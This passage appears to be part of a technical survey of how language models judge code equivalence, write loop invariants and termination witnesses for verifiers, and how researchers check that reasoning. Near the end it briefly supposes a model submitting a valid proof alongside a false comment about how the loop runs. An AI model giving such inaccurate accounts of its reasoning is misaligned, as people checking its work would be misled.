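Patch 1 pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two. Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and pads the remainder to two digits. The model, given no set structure for its reasoning, judged the patches equivalent because both give "76" for the year 476.

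This argument has two faults. The first is that it checks only one year, which is easy to repair, since the last two digits of any year from 1 to 9999 are its remainder after division by 100. The second is that the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so Python never reaches the built-in `format` that the argument relies on. When Patch 1 passes 476, the model's only example, to this function, the program stops with an error, which disproves the model's verdict.

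Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if the project's test suite gives the same results for both. This definition is weaker than requiring the patches to agree on every input. Because the suite is finite, a model could in principle prove equivalence in this sense by following each relevant test through the code.

### What equivalence benchmarks measure

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The pairs fall into six categories of equal size:

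| Language | How the two programs differ | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One lacks some code, which may or may not have had an effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| CUDA (for graphics processors) | A compiler reorganised loops and memory use | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | A search tool looked for a faster sequence of instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python | Different solutions to one contest problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
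| Python | Renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python | Different solutions with renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% |

(The second column describes the equivalent pairs for CUDA. The other CUDA pairs come from different computations.)

Models with accuracy near 50% often gave the same answer to almost every pair rather than guessing at random. In the CUDA category, o1-mini was right on 99.0% of the inequivalent pairs and 2.5% of the equivalent ones. Even o3-mini, the best model overall, recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs. The compiler had changed the programs in these pairs so much that they looked unrelated. The inequivalent pairs were unrelated, so a correct "no" is weak evidence that a model found a difference in behaviour.

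A correct verdict of equivalence can be equally weak. o3-mini correctly judged two CUDA programs that multiply a matrix by a vector to be equivalent. One of the programs contains two commands that make its threads wait for one another before using shared memory. Li and colleagues deleted first one command and then the other, which lets threads read or overwrite data too early. o3-mini still answered "equivalent" both times, so its original verdict probably didn't depend on the synchronisation, although the equivalence does. After a hint about the missing commands, the model rejected both altered versions and explained the problem accurately, but the hint had already pointed to the fault.

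The main EquiBench prompt allows only "yes" or "no", so it produces no explanations to score. Asking four models to reason step by step before answering made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 71.5% to 71.9% for o1-mini and fell by about 2 points for the other three.

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) tests models on SeqCoBench, an earlier benchmark that pairs short Python programs with edited versions. Four kinds of edit preserve the program's behaviour, including renaming variables and swapping operands (`a > b` becomes `b < a`), and six others change it, for example by replacing `+` with `-`. The score measures how well a model ranks equivalent pairs above the rest, and a random ranking would score about 42. Simple measures of textual overlap scored 48 to 55, and seven of the eight open-weight models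 scored 51 or less. The hardest behaviour-changing edit to detect was `is` to `is not`, and the easiest was the substitution of an unrelated program, so changes were harder to detect when the two texts looked more alike.

Such small edits are no longer very difficult to judge. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that o4-mini judged 97% of a SeqCoBench sample correctly. They then built a harder set, PolyHuman, from contest solutions that people had written in C++, Java and Python. Each non-equivalent pair has an accepted and a rejected solution to the same problem. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini was right on 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of non-equivalent ones. It was more likely to judge non-equivalent pairs equivalent on harder problems.

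That is the opposite of the bias in CUDA, but reliance on resemblance could explain both. Restructured CUDA programs look different but do the same thing, while a rejected contest solution is usually an attempt at the same result as the accepted one that fails on a few inputs. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini relied partly on similarity.

They also read the chains of thought behind 81 wrong verdicts. Some models lacked knowledge needed to judge the pair. Others concluded too early, misunderstood what the code was for, or got a detail of the implementation wrong. Several failures involved loops and branches. Like the failures that Abdollahi and colleagues read, these all ended in a wrong verdict, so they don't show the reasons behind right verdicts.

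The labels in PolyHuman and the contest categories of EquiBench can be wrong, because they count two programs as equivalent if both passed the contest site's tests. A model that found an untested input on which the programs differ would be marked wrong even though its explanation was valid.

### Making the model fill in an argument

Ugare and Chandra wanted to stop models from guessing, so they wrote a template that an agent must complete before it answers. The agent can search and read the whole project but can't run its code or tests. For two patches, the template asks for:

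1. **Definition.** Two patches are equivalent if the test suite gives the same results for both.
2. **Premises.** What each patch changes, and what the tests check.
3. **Claims.** For each test, whether it passes or fails with each patch, with a trace through the code to show why.
4. **Counterexample.** A test with different results, if the answer is "not equivalent". Otherwise, a reason why no such test exists.
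5. **Conclusion.** The verdict, derived from the definition and the claims.

For the Django patches, the agent followed the trace to the file's own `format` function. It named a test for years before 1000 as the counterexample and answered "not equivalent".

They also adapted the template for two other tasks. In fault localization, the agent must find the lines that cause a Java test to fail, and a prediction counts as correct only if its first five guesses cover every faulty location. In code question answering, models grade the agent's free-text answers against criteria written by experts.

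| Task | Model | Free-form reasoning | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 patches compared with a reference fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 200 patches compared with a reference fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Faulty lines for 90 bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| Faulty lines for 90 bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
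| 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The gains are clear for patches and doubtful elsewhere, especially for Sonnet. It is harder to tell whether they reflect better reasoning. For the patches, Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because checking each step would need expert review. They acknowledge that flawed reasoning can still produce a right answer.

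The accuracy figures for the difficult pairs are consistent with a split of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. On that split, the template raised Opus's correct answers from 78 to 93 on the equivalent pairs and from 55 to 58 on the others. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer false alarms, whereas the Django example is a missed difference. False alarms may have fallen because the template allows the answer "not equivalent" only if the model names a test that would show the difference, which would rule out answers based on a vague suspicion.

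The agent also took 28 steps on average instead of 10. Ugare and Chandra didn't test a free-form prompt that made the agent read as much code, so they can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra reading.

They say the template prevents agents from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, but their own review of the remaining errors contradicts this. Some agents assumed what a function does instead of tracing it. Others guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names, or found a real difference and wrongly dismissed it. Labelling a field "trace" does not stop a model from writing a false trace in it.

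The questions about code provide the best evidence on explanations, because the grading covers what the answer says. One question asks whether two ways of looking up a value differ. The free-form answer scored 79% because it implied that an invalid key could occur. With the template, the agent traced where the keys come from, showed that they are always valid, and scored 100%. On another question, the agent traced five functions and concluded that a check was needed, but it scored 57% because it missed a sixth place in the code that already handles the problem. Opus's average gain of 8.7 points over 15 questions would take about six gains as large as the first question's, so it doesn't rest on a single case, but the sample is still small.

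A completed template is easier to review than a free-form argument, but a person or another model still has to check it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules, instead of a model, decide when an agent has gathered enough evidence for a verdict.

### Turning an explanation into facts

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, let a program do part of the checking. Their first test involved 20 bugs in which C++ code uses a variable before giving it a value. A detection tool had already found the bugs, so the only question was whether an agent could explain them. The pipeline works like this:

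1. An agent receives the error report, searches the code and writes an explanation of the cause.
2. A model fetches any relevant code that the explanation leaves out.
3. A model turns the explanation and the code into a trace that links the place where the variable has no value to the place where the program uses it.
4. A model rewrites the trace as facts in Datalog, a logic language, using a fixed vocabulary. One fact might be that `data_` is uninitialised at line 375 of a certain file.
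5. A Datalog engine checks whether the facts satisfy a condition written in advance.

For these bugs, the condition is

∃ x, y, p, q: uninitialized(x, p) ∧ flow(x, p, y, q) ∧ use(y, q)

The condition holds when some variable x has no value at place p, its content flows to y at place q, and the program uses y there. An explanation that names the right variable but doesn't connect it to the failing line doesn't satisfy the condition.

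The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After one round of translation, the engine proved 18 of the 88. When Sistla and colleagues ran the translation five times and combined the facts, the engine proved 36, covering 13 of the bugs. With a stronger translator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it proved 27 in a single round. The engine didn't prove any of the 12 invalid explanations, which is encouraging, but 12 is a small sample.

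### What "don't know" means

If the facts don't satisfy the condition, the output is "don't know", which doesn't mean the explanation is wrong. Usually the translator had left out a fact that was in the explanation. After five rounds, 64 explanations had a "don't know", and 52 of them (81%) were valid, compared with 88% of all the explanations. A "don't know" should therefore barely change a programmer's opinion of an explanation.

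A "yes" is more informative, but it covers only part of a complete check, which must show that the code implies the facts and that the facts imply the condition. Sistla and colleagues check only the second part and leave the first to future work, so if the translator invents a flow from `a` to `b`, the engine accepts it.

Combining rounds makes this risk larger. Sistla and colleagues argue that extra rounds are safe because they only add missing facts and the formal check will catch any inconsistency. But this condition requires only that certain facts exist, so an additional fact can help satisfy it and can't make it fail. A false fact from the fifth round that fills a gap would turn a "don't know" into a "yes".

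The translation may also differ from the explanation. In step 3, the model is told that the explanation may gloss over details and that it should fill in missing links from the code. This is sensible for producing a complete proof, but it also lets the model repair a faulty explanation before the engine checks it. The proof would then support the repaired argument, while the programmer reads the original. People had judged all 36 proved explanations valid, so there is no sign that this happened here. Such a repair would be more worrying in an automated tool whose users see only the "yes".

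### Checking answers about equivalence

To argue that two programs are equivalent, a model describes each as facts about which values flow where and which conditions control them, and lists which variables correspond. The engine accepts the programs as equivalent if every relevant variable at the end of one has an equivalent counterpart in the other. It has no information about what functions do, so two function calls match only if the functions have the same name and equivalent inputs.

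In one query, the original code calls `has_value()` and the new code calls `IsEmpty()`. The agent judged the two versions equivalent because, by common C++ convention, having a value is the opposite of being empty. It kept this view even after seeing the definitions, which show that one function checks whether data is present and the other checks whether the message has a length of zero. A message can be present and still have a length of zero. The engine correctly rejected the equivalence, but it did so because the names differ, and would also have rejected two identical functions with different names.

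Sistla and colleagues tried 20 queries. The prose and the tables disagree on some totals, but the tables give these results:

| Programs | Agent's verdict | Engine's result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
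| Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |

The engine confirmed nine correct verdicts, caught six of the agent's eight errors, and did not confirm three correct verdicts. One of those three involved a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` statements.

The engine caught six of the eight errors, but it returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 queries, and a checker that always returned that answer would have caught the same six. The useful results are the three equivalences the engine accepted, all of them correct. A result of "not equivalent" is closer to "unknown", because it means that the facts failed to match and doesn't come with an input on which the programs differ. Sistla and colleagues also chose 15 of the queries because their vocabulary could describe them fully, so the rates wouldn't carry over to ordinary code.

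### Code that isn't in the prompt

Sometimes nobody can say whether an explanation is valid, because the code in front of the model doesn't settle the question:

```c
int first_item(struct Box *box) {
    int *start = box->items;
    memset(box, 0, sizeof(struct Box));
    return start[0];
}
```

Whether this function always returns 0 depends on the definition of `struct Box`, which is missing. If `items` is an array inside the structure, `memset` fills it with zeros and the function returns 0. If `items` is a pointer, `memset` erases the pointer but not the numbers it pointed to, and the function may return something else.

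The example, with the names changed, comes from *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the one behind *CodeMind*). The paper defines a completion as the fragment plus enough added code to make a whole program, and a completion model as the set of admissible completions. A claim that a bug exists is correct if at least one admissible completion has the bug, while a claim that the code is safe is correct only if every admissible completion is safe. Equivalence claims are of the second kind, so they must hold for every input and every admissible version of the missing code.

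On this account, "it returns zero" is neither valid nor invalid as an explanation of `first_item` until someone specifies what `items` is, but "it returns zero if `items` is an array" is valid without further information. The agent that accepted `IsEmpty()` left out this kind of condition.

Liu and colleagues built a tool, WitGen, to expose such assumptions. Given a function and an alleged bug, GPT-5.4 writes the missing code and an input that should trigger the bug. The tool runs the result and uses a separate check, such as a memory-error detector, to determine whether the bug occurred. WitGen produced a working demonstration for 58 of 65 real bugs and for 11 of 27 false reports.

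One of the false reports concerned a small function in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The function writes a character to the next position in a buffer without checking for space. WitGen's demonstration created a buffer with room for one character and called the function twice, which caused a real overflow. But cURL's developers had rejected the report because callers must check for space first. A demonstration that runs therefore proves that the bug can occur in some program containing the function, but not necessarily in the program people use.

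When Liu and colleagues added the missing assumption to the prompt, all 11 of these demonstrations disappeared. They take this as evidence that many false reports come from too little context rather than bad reasoning. The evidence is limited because they wrote each assumption by hand to match the reason the report was false. GPT-5.4 respects such assumptions once it has them, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have found them itself.

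The framework also doesn't specify which completions are reasonable, and a generous choice makes almost any claim correct. Liu and colleagues show that another rejected cURL report becomes correct if the computer stores time as a 65-bit number, which the C standard technically permits. A file search would also often find the missing code. The free-form argument about the Django patches is correct under a completion in which `format` is Python's built-in function, but the agent had access to the whole project, and the definition that made its argument false was in the same file as the patch.

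## Loop invariants and termination arguments submitted to verifiers

An argument that covers every input usually has to deal with loops, and it can't follow each iteration because the number of iterations depends on the input. The standard tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. A program verifier, unlike Sistla and colleagues' engine, works from the code itself, so when a model writes its argument as an invariant, the result doesn't depend on another model's reading of the program.

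### Three conditions

This loop adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
int i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < n) {
    i = i + 1;
    s = s + i;
}
```

Assume n is at least 0 and integers can grow without limit. The goal is 2s = n(n + 1) when the loop ends. For n = 4, s is 10 and both sides are 20.

Write P for what is true before the loop, B for the loop condition, S for the loop body and Q for the goal. In Hoare logic, the usual system for such proofs, an invariant I proves Q if it meets three conditions:

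1. Entry: P ⇒ I. The invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop.
2. Preservation: {I ∧ B} S {I}. If I and B are true and the body runs once, I is still true.
3. Exit: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. If I is true and the loop condition is false, the goal is true.

A verifier turns each condition into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that break a formula. Preservation has to hold from every state in which I and B are true, including states that the program never reaches. Here are four candidates for the loop above:

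| Candidate | Entry | Preservation | Exit | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 2i | holds | fails | fails | False |
| s ≥ i | holds | fails | fails | True, but not inductive |
| s ≥ i and i ≥ 0 | holds | holds | fails | Inductive, but too weak for the goal |
| 2s = i(i + 1) and i ≤ n | holds | holds | holds | None |

The claim s ≤ 2i is true on the first four visits to the top of the loop, when s is 0, 1, 3 and 6. It is false on the fifth, when i is 4 and s is 10. A model that had traced only a short run could easily propose it.

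The claim s ≥ i is true in every run, but one iteration doesn't always preserve it. From i = −5 and s = −5, the body gives i = −4 and s = −9. The program never reaches that starting state, but the claim doesn't exclude it. Adding i ≥ 0 excludes it, and the two claims together are inductive because the new s is s + i + 1, which is at least i + 1 when s ≥ 0. At exit, though, they only imply s ≥ n. The state n = 3, i = 3, s = 100 satisfies both claims but not the goal.

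The last candidate works. At entry it reduces to 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ n. After one iteration, twice the new s is i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2), which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. At exit, i ≥ n and i ≤ n give i = n, so the formula becomes the goal. Without the clause i ≤ n, the solver could derive only i ≥ n, and the proof would fail.

Only the first candidate makes a false claim about the program, but a verifier rejects both it and the second because preservation fails. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the program can reach the state from which preservation failed.

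### From Daikon to verifiers

Researchers began to test language models on invariants in 2023. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes how Kexin Pei and colleagues trained models on annotated Java programs and compared their predictions with those of Daikon, a tool that runs a program and reports properties that held in every run. The trained models did about as well as Daikon, according to *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024). Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Quokka* that Daikon's reports can be false for inputs nobody ran, and that the comparison could reject a ≥ 1 when Daikon wrote a > 0, which is equivalent for integers. In the loop above, tests with n no greater than 3 would not expose s ≤ 2i as false.

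Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, sent invariants written by language models to Frama-C, a verifier for C that doesn't look for invariants itself. Their test set had 469 programs, each with one loop and true assertions. GPT-4 gave 15 responses per program, and for 293 programs at least one response contained a complete proof.

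They then pooled the responses and pruned them with an older algorithm called Houdini, which attaches every candidate clause to the loop and deletes any that fails on entry. It also deletes any clause that an iteration can make false even when all the other candidates are assumed to hold, and it repeats these checks until nothing more fails. If the pool held every clause in the table above, Houdini would delete s ≤ 2i and keep the rest, which prove the goal. Pruning raised the total to 383 programs. In the 90 extra cases, GPT-4 had written every clause the proof needed, but had mixed them with bad ones or scattered them over several responses. Asking the model to repair its failures brought the total to 398. Ultimate Automizer, a verifier that finds its own invariants without a language model, proved 430, but failed on 31 that the GPT-4 system solved.

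Kamath and colleagues sorted the 71 remaining failures by the invariant each program needed. In 44 cases, the invariant had to contain an "or", typically because the loop behaves differently in different phases. Nine cases needed a more precise invariant. In one of those, the model's invariant was k = x + y + z, x ≤ y and y = z, which is inductive, but the proof needed x = y. In ten cases, the model's invariants were correct but Frama-C rejected them.

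In *Lemur* (2023), a model suggests deductive steps and automated reasoners validate them. If proving a suggested property creates a new goal, the system calls the model again for that goal. LaM4Inv (2024) splits the partly correct answers from several attempts into pieces and keeps those that pass a check of all runs up to a fixed length. It solved 309 of the 316 programs in its own benchmark. When Wei and colleagues ran Ultimate Automizer alone on the same programs, it solved 299 in ten seconds.

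### Which condition fails

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked models from 2024 for a separate candidate invariant for each condition on 210 problems. GPT-4o's success rate was 45% for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. It found a candidate for each of the three conditions on 26 problems, but when asked to combine them, it solved only 15 of those problems.

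Preservation is the hardest condition to meet with a useful statement, and the figures fit that. But they are an odd measure of difficulty, because each condition alone has a trivial answer. "True" passes entry and preservation, and "false" passes preservation and exit, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100% on preservation. The rates therefore show how often GPT-4o wrote something substantial that also passed, in a logical notation that is probably less common in its training data than C.

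Wei and colleagues' benchmark (first called InvBench) has 866 longer C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The model chooses one loop and writes one invariant. Ultimate Automizer then checks in parallel whether the invariant is true of the program and whether the goal follows if the invariant is assumed. Both checks are necessary. Without the first, the model could propose i > n at the top of the example loop, and assuming this would rule out every run, so any goal would follow.

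The first check is more lenient than the three conditions. Ultimate Automizer can find supporting facts by itself, so it could accept s ≥ i after proving that i is never negative. A pass means the claim is true, whether or not it is inductive on its own.

Models make many true claims by that standard. Llama 3.1 8B got 342 invariants verified, Claude Opus 4.5 got 689, and GPT-5.2 got 710, which covers 82% of the programs. Two solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's count to 764, while a prompt for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 639. Few of the invariants made a new proof possible. GPT-5.2's let Ultimate Automizer solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone in 60 seconds, and one that it couldn't solve alone in 500 seconds. There was little room for a larger gain because the benchmark consists mostly of programs that the tool can solve given enough time. The Lemur paper has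 a harder set of programs, none of which the tool solved alone in ten minutes, and GPT-5.2's invariants let it solve 24 of them.

### What feedback repairs

When a proof fails, the verifier reports which condition failed and sometimes the values that broke it. Akhond and colleagues asked models to repair 420 incorrect invariants. GPT-4o repaired 6% when it saw the error message and 16% when it also saw the values. In one case, its invariant failed for n = −1. The repaired version handled −1 but failed for −2, the next one handled −2 but failed elsewhere, and the model eventually returned to its first invariant and started again.

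Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different kind of feedback in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. Their tool, LORIS, asks the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed. Another session of the model rewrites each step as a logical implication, and an SMT solver checks it. LORIS then gives the model the invalid step as feedback.

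In one example, a counter j starts at 1 and the loop runs while j ≤ m. Each pass raises or lowers a by one, and the goal is to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m. The model proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1 and that m > 0. These claims are all true, but they don't prove the goal. In its proof, the model inferred that j = m + 1 at the end because j > m. The solver rejected this step, because a number greater than m needn't be m + 1. After being told this, the model added the missing clause, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof went through.

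The rejected step's conclusion is true, since j is m + 1 whenever the loop ends, and a comparison with recorded executions would have passed it. But the conclusion doesn't follow from what the model had established. Vaguer feedback made things worse. When Li and colleagues said only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its main clause with the goal itself. That claim is also true, but it isn't inductive, because one more increment from a = m breaks it.

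LORIS ran five times on each of 460 C programs. From the reported counts, one can work out how often feedback rescued a run whose first attempt had failed:

| Model | Runs proved at the first attempt | Other runs proved after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 85% |

These rates are far above Akhond and colleagues' 16%, but a LORIS run could last up to ten minutes or 150,000 tokens, so part of the gain must come from more attempts. LaM4Inv had the same limits and also retries, using counterexamples as feedback. With GPT-4.1, it proved 84.6% of runs, while LORIS proved 93.1%. This suggests that feedback on reasoning steps works better than counterexamples, although the two systems differ in other ways.

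LORIS didn't help when the model had misunderstood the whole program. In one loop, a branch that makes y negative runs only if y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. But z always equals 10w and y never exceeds 100x, so the branch would need y > z ≥ 100x ≥ y, which is impossible. GPT-4.1 didn't notice this, so it wrote invariants for negative values of y and kept adjusting them after feedback. In other cases the model responded to a failed preservation check by weakening or deleting the invariant, when it needed to add a clause. One candidate, "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", was true but not inductive, because it didn't link each equation to a setting of a flag. The model replaced it with a weaker statement about remainders, which the loop preserves but which doesn't prove the goal.

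Training can teach a model to use the verifier's errors. King and Koutavas (*Learning from Mutants*, 2026) started with verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and damaged their invariants with 26 kinds of edit. They kept each damaged version that failed verification and trained small models to recover the original invariant from the broken one and the error message. In the example loop, some edits would leave the invariant true but insufficient (dropping i ≤ n), some would make it false (adding i < n, which is untrue on the last visit), and some would produce text that Dafny can't parse. On 472 test programs, without examples in the prompt, the share verified rose from 8.1% to 50.8% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers also trained on examples with the invariant removed, and adding the damaged examples to these helped when the model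 could retry with the verifier's feedback.

### Arguments that a loop ends, or never does

The three conditions don't establish that a loop ends. The usual argument for termination uses a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that is bounded below while the loop runs and falls on every iteration. In the summing loop, n − i is a ranking function. The body runs only when i < n, so n − i is at least 1 at the start of each iteration, and the body lowers it by 1. The loop therefore ends after at most n iterations.

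The quantity used to prove termination must decrease on every pass and have a lower bound. If the loop condition were i ≠ n and n were −3, n − i would still fall by one on every pass, but it would start at −3 and decrease forever, so the loop would never terminate. The statement "the gap shrinks by one each time" would be true but would not prove termination.

To show that a loop can run forever, one needs a set of states that the program can reach, that always satisfy the loop condition, and that the body never leaves. Take this program, where `any_int()` may return any integer:

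```c
int x = any_int();
while (x % 2 == 0) {
    x = x + 2;
}
```

The invariant "x is even" shows that the program can run forever. The program can start at x = 0, every even x satisfies the loop condition, and adding 2 keeps x even. In SV-COMP, a tool that claims a program may never end must submit such an argument as a non-termination witness, a graph of program points and the steps between them. For this program, the graph leads from the start to the top of the loop, then through the body under the assumption `x % 2 == 0`, and back to the top. A separate tool, the validator, checks that the program has such an infinite run.

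### Right verdicts with rejected witnesses

The invariant studies mostly give the model a true goal and ask only for the argument, so they provide little evidence about right verdicts with bad explanations. Termination tasks ask for both a verdict and an argument. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025, about two thirds of which always terminate. The model answers "terminates", "may not terminate" or "unknown", and must add a witness if it answers "may not terminate".

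| Model | F1, programs that always end | F1, programs that may not | Right "may not terminate" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

(F1 combines how often a model's verdicts of one kind are right with how many programs of that kind it finds. A perfect score is 1.)

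The two strongest models almost always correctly identified the programs that might run forever, but the validator rejected their argument in nearly 60% of those cases. GPT-5 would have come second in the competition, ahead of Ultimate Automizer, with a voting scheme that answered "unknown" unless ten attempts agreed.

A correct verdict of "terminates" earns two points without a ranking function, while a correct "may not terminate" earns one point with a valid witness and none without. GPT-5 gave valid witnesses for 40.7% of the programs that may not terminate, which make up about a third of the benchmark. Only about one program in seven therefore got both a correct verdict and a checked argument. For the programs that always terminate, it is unknown whether GPT-5 based its correct verdicts on a ranking function or guessed.

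Sultan and colleagues separated badly formatted witnesses from well-formed ones that the validator rejected. The formatting error rate was zero for GPT-5, about 5% for Claude and Qwen, and about 25% for CWM, so for most models the main problem was content. Content errors include both a wrong line in the graph and a misunderstanding of the loop, and they don't report how many rejections had each cause. They also used a single validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators accepts it.

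Models seem much less likely to produce valid witnesses for longer programs. GPT-5's valid witnesses were for programs averaging about 4,900 tokens, and its rejected ones were for programs averaging about 10,400. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness in 80% of attempts, twice its rate on the full set.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler argument for those short programs, in which the model had to state exactly which inputs make the program run forever. One program repeats its loop while y > 0. If x is negative, the body sets y to −x − 1, and otherwise it lowers y by 1. CWM correctly answered "x < −1 and y > 0". With x = −5, for instance, y becomes 4 and stays 4, while with x = −1 it becomes 0 and the loop ends. Claude got 87% of these right, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 further programs with products and squares, it got 77%. In some of its wrong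 answers there, it named only some of the inputs that run forever, so a true claim was scored as an error. Some programs got a correct answer in one format and a wrong one in the other, so some of the failures were due to the format.

### What a rejection shows

The main objection to using verifiers as judges of reasoning is that they reject sound reasoning too. Wei and colleagues looked by hand at 50 cases in which Ultimate Automizer had run out of time:

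| What the model had written | Cases |
|---|---|
| A false invariant | 7 |
| The goal itself, or nearly | 23 |
| Something true but trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A strong, true invariant | 5 |
| A true invariant, in a program whose assertion was wrong | 6 |

Only seven of the 50 sampled invariants that timed out (14%) contain a false claim about the program. The sample excludes invariants that the solver refuted outright, so 14% isn't the rate for all failures, but it shows that we can infer little about the model from an inconclusive result.

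In one case, c and y both start at 0 and rise by 1 on every pass, and the model proposed c = y. This is easy to prove by hand, but the solver could not prove it within the limit, apparently because the same program also adds up fifth powers. In another case, the loop adds up whole numbers and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2. Wei and colleagues count this as a trivial rewording of the goal, y² − 2x + y = 0. It is also inductive, by the same algebra as in the summing loop, so it is a very good explanation. It failed only in that it gave the solver no simpler problem to work on.

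Some results change with the verifier's time limit alone. With GPT-5.2's invariants, Ultimate Automizer solved 710 programs when given 500 seconds for each, 761 when given 1,200 seconds and 763 when given 1,800. The 500-second limit was therefore too short for 51 programs that had usable invariants and could be solved in 1,200 seconds.

Syntax errors cause other rejections. Some invariants that Akhond and colleagues labeled incorrect failed because the stray word "code" preceded them, and one was repaired by deleting the word. A model that can't write the verifier's notation may still understand the loop, but it would be hard to credit it for an argument that nobody can check.

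A programmer can check whether a rejected invariant is false by running the program on many inputs and testing the claim at the top of the loop. A single violation proves the invariant false, but an invariant that passes every test may still be false. None of these studies sorted all its rejected invariants this way, so their results don't show what share of them misdescribe the program.

### What acceptance guarantees

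A verifier's acceptance is much stronger evidence than its rejection. If the verifier has no bugs, an accepted goal is true for every input that meets the assumptions. How useful this guarantee is depends on the goal, the assumptions and the kind of proof.

Many of these studies prove partial correctness, meaning that the goal is true if the loop ends. Suppose the programmer forgets the line `i = i + 1` in the summing loop. Then i and s stay at 0, and the program never returns for any n above 0. The invariant "i = 0 and s = 0" still passes all three conditions. At exit, i ≥ n and n ≥ 0 force n to be 0, and the goal becomes 0 = 0. Frama-C's proofs in Kamath and colleagues' study and in LORIS are of this kind. Dafny by default also demands a ranking function, which it calls a loop variant, and would reject the broken loop. (King and Koutavas left the existing variants in place and tested only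 the invariants.)

A weak specification can be proved with a weak invariant. If the specification of the summing loop required only s ≥ n, then "s ≥ i and i ≥ 0" would be enough to prove it. The same invariant would also work for a buggy loop that adds 2i on each pass, so the verifier would accept both programs. Benchmark specifications can also be wrong, as six assertions in Wei and colleagues' sample were, and a valid proof then shows only that the program meets the wrong specification.

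The proof above also assumes that integers can grow without limit. In C, an `int` usually has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The sum from 1 to n passes that limit at n = 65,536, after which the proof no longer describes the compiled program. A verifier can check for overflow, but then it needs an upper limit on n as a further assumption.

The verifier checks only the formal statement. A model could submit "2s = i(i + 1) and i ≤ n" with a false comment that the loop runs n + 1 times, and the proof would still succeed. A successful proof also doesn't show how the model found the invariant. The formula for the sum of the first n numbers is common in school textbooks, so a model could recall it without following the loop.

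## Changing the program or the reasoning to see what drives the verdict

To find out what drives a verdict, researchers can edit the program the model reads or the reasoning text that comes before the verdict.

A semantics-preserving change, such as renaming a variable, does not affect the program's behaviour, so it should not change the verdict. A small change to the logic, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, should change the verdict whenever it changes the output. Both tests are needed because a model that recognises a function as "the one that sums the even numbers", without following its loop, will correctly keep its verdict when a variable is renamed, but will also keep it when a condition changes.

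### Five rewrites of the same program

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose experts read the explanations on LiveCodeBench, also rewrote the programs of LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval in five ways. They renamed a variable, argument or function, mirrored a comparison (`0 == n % 2` for `n % 2 == 0`), swapped the two branches of an `if` statement and negated its condition, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or unrolled a loop. Take this function:

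```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Unrolling first makes the loop a `while` loop and then moves its last pass, or its last two, outside:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
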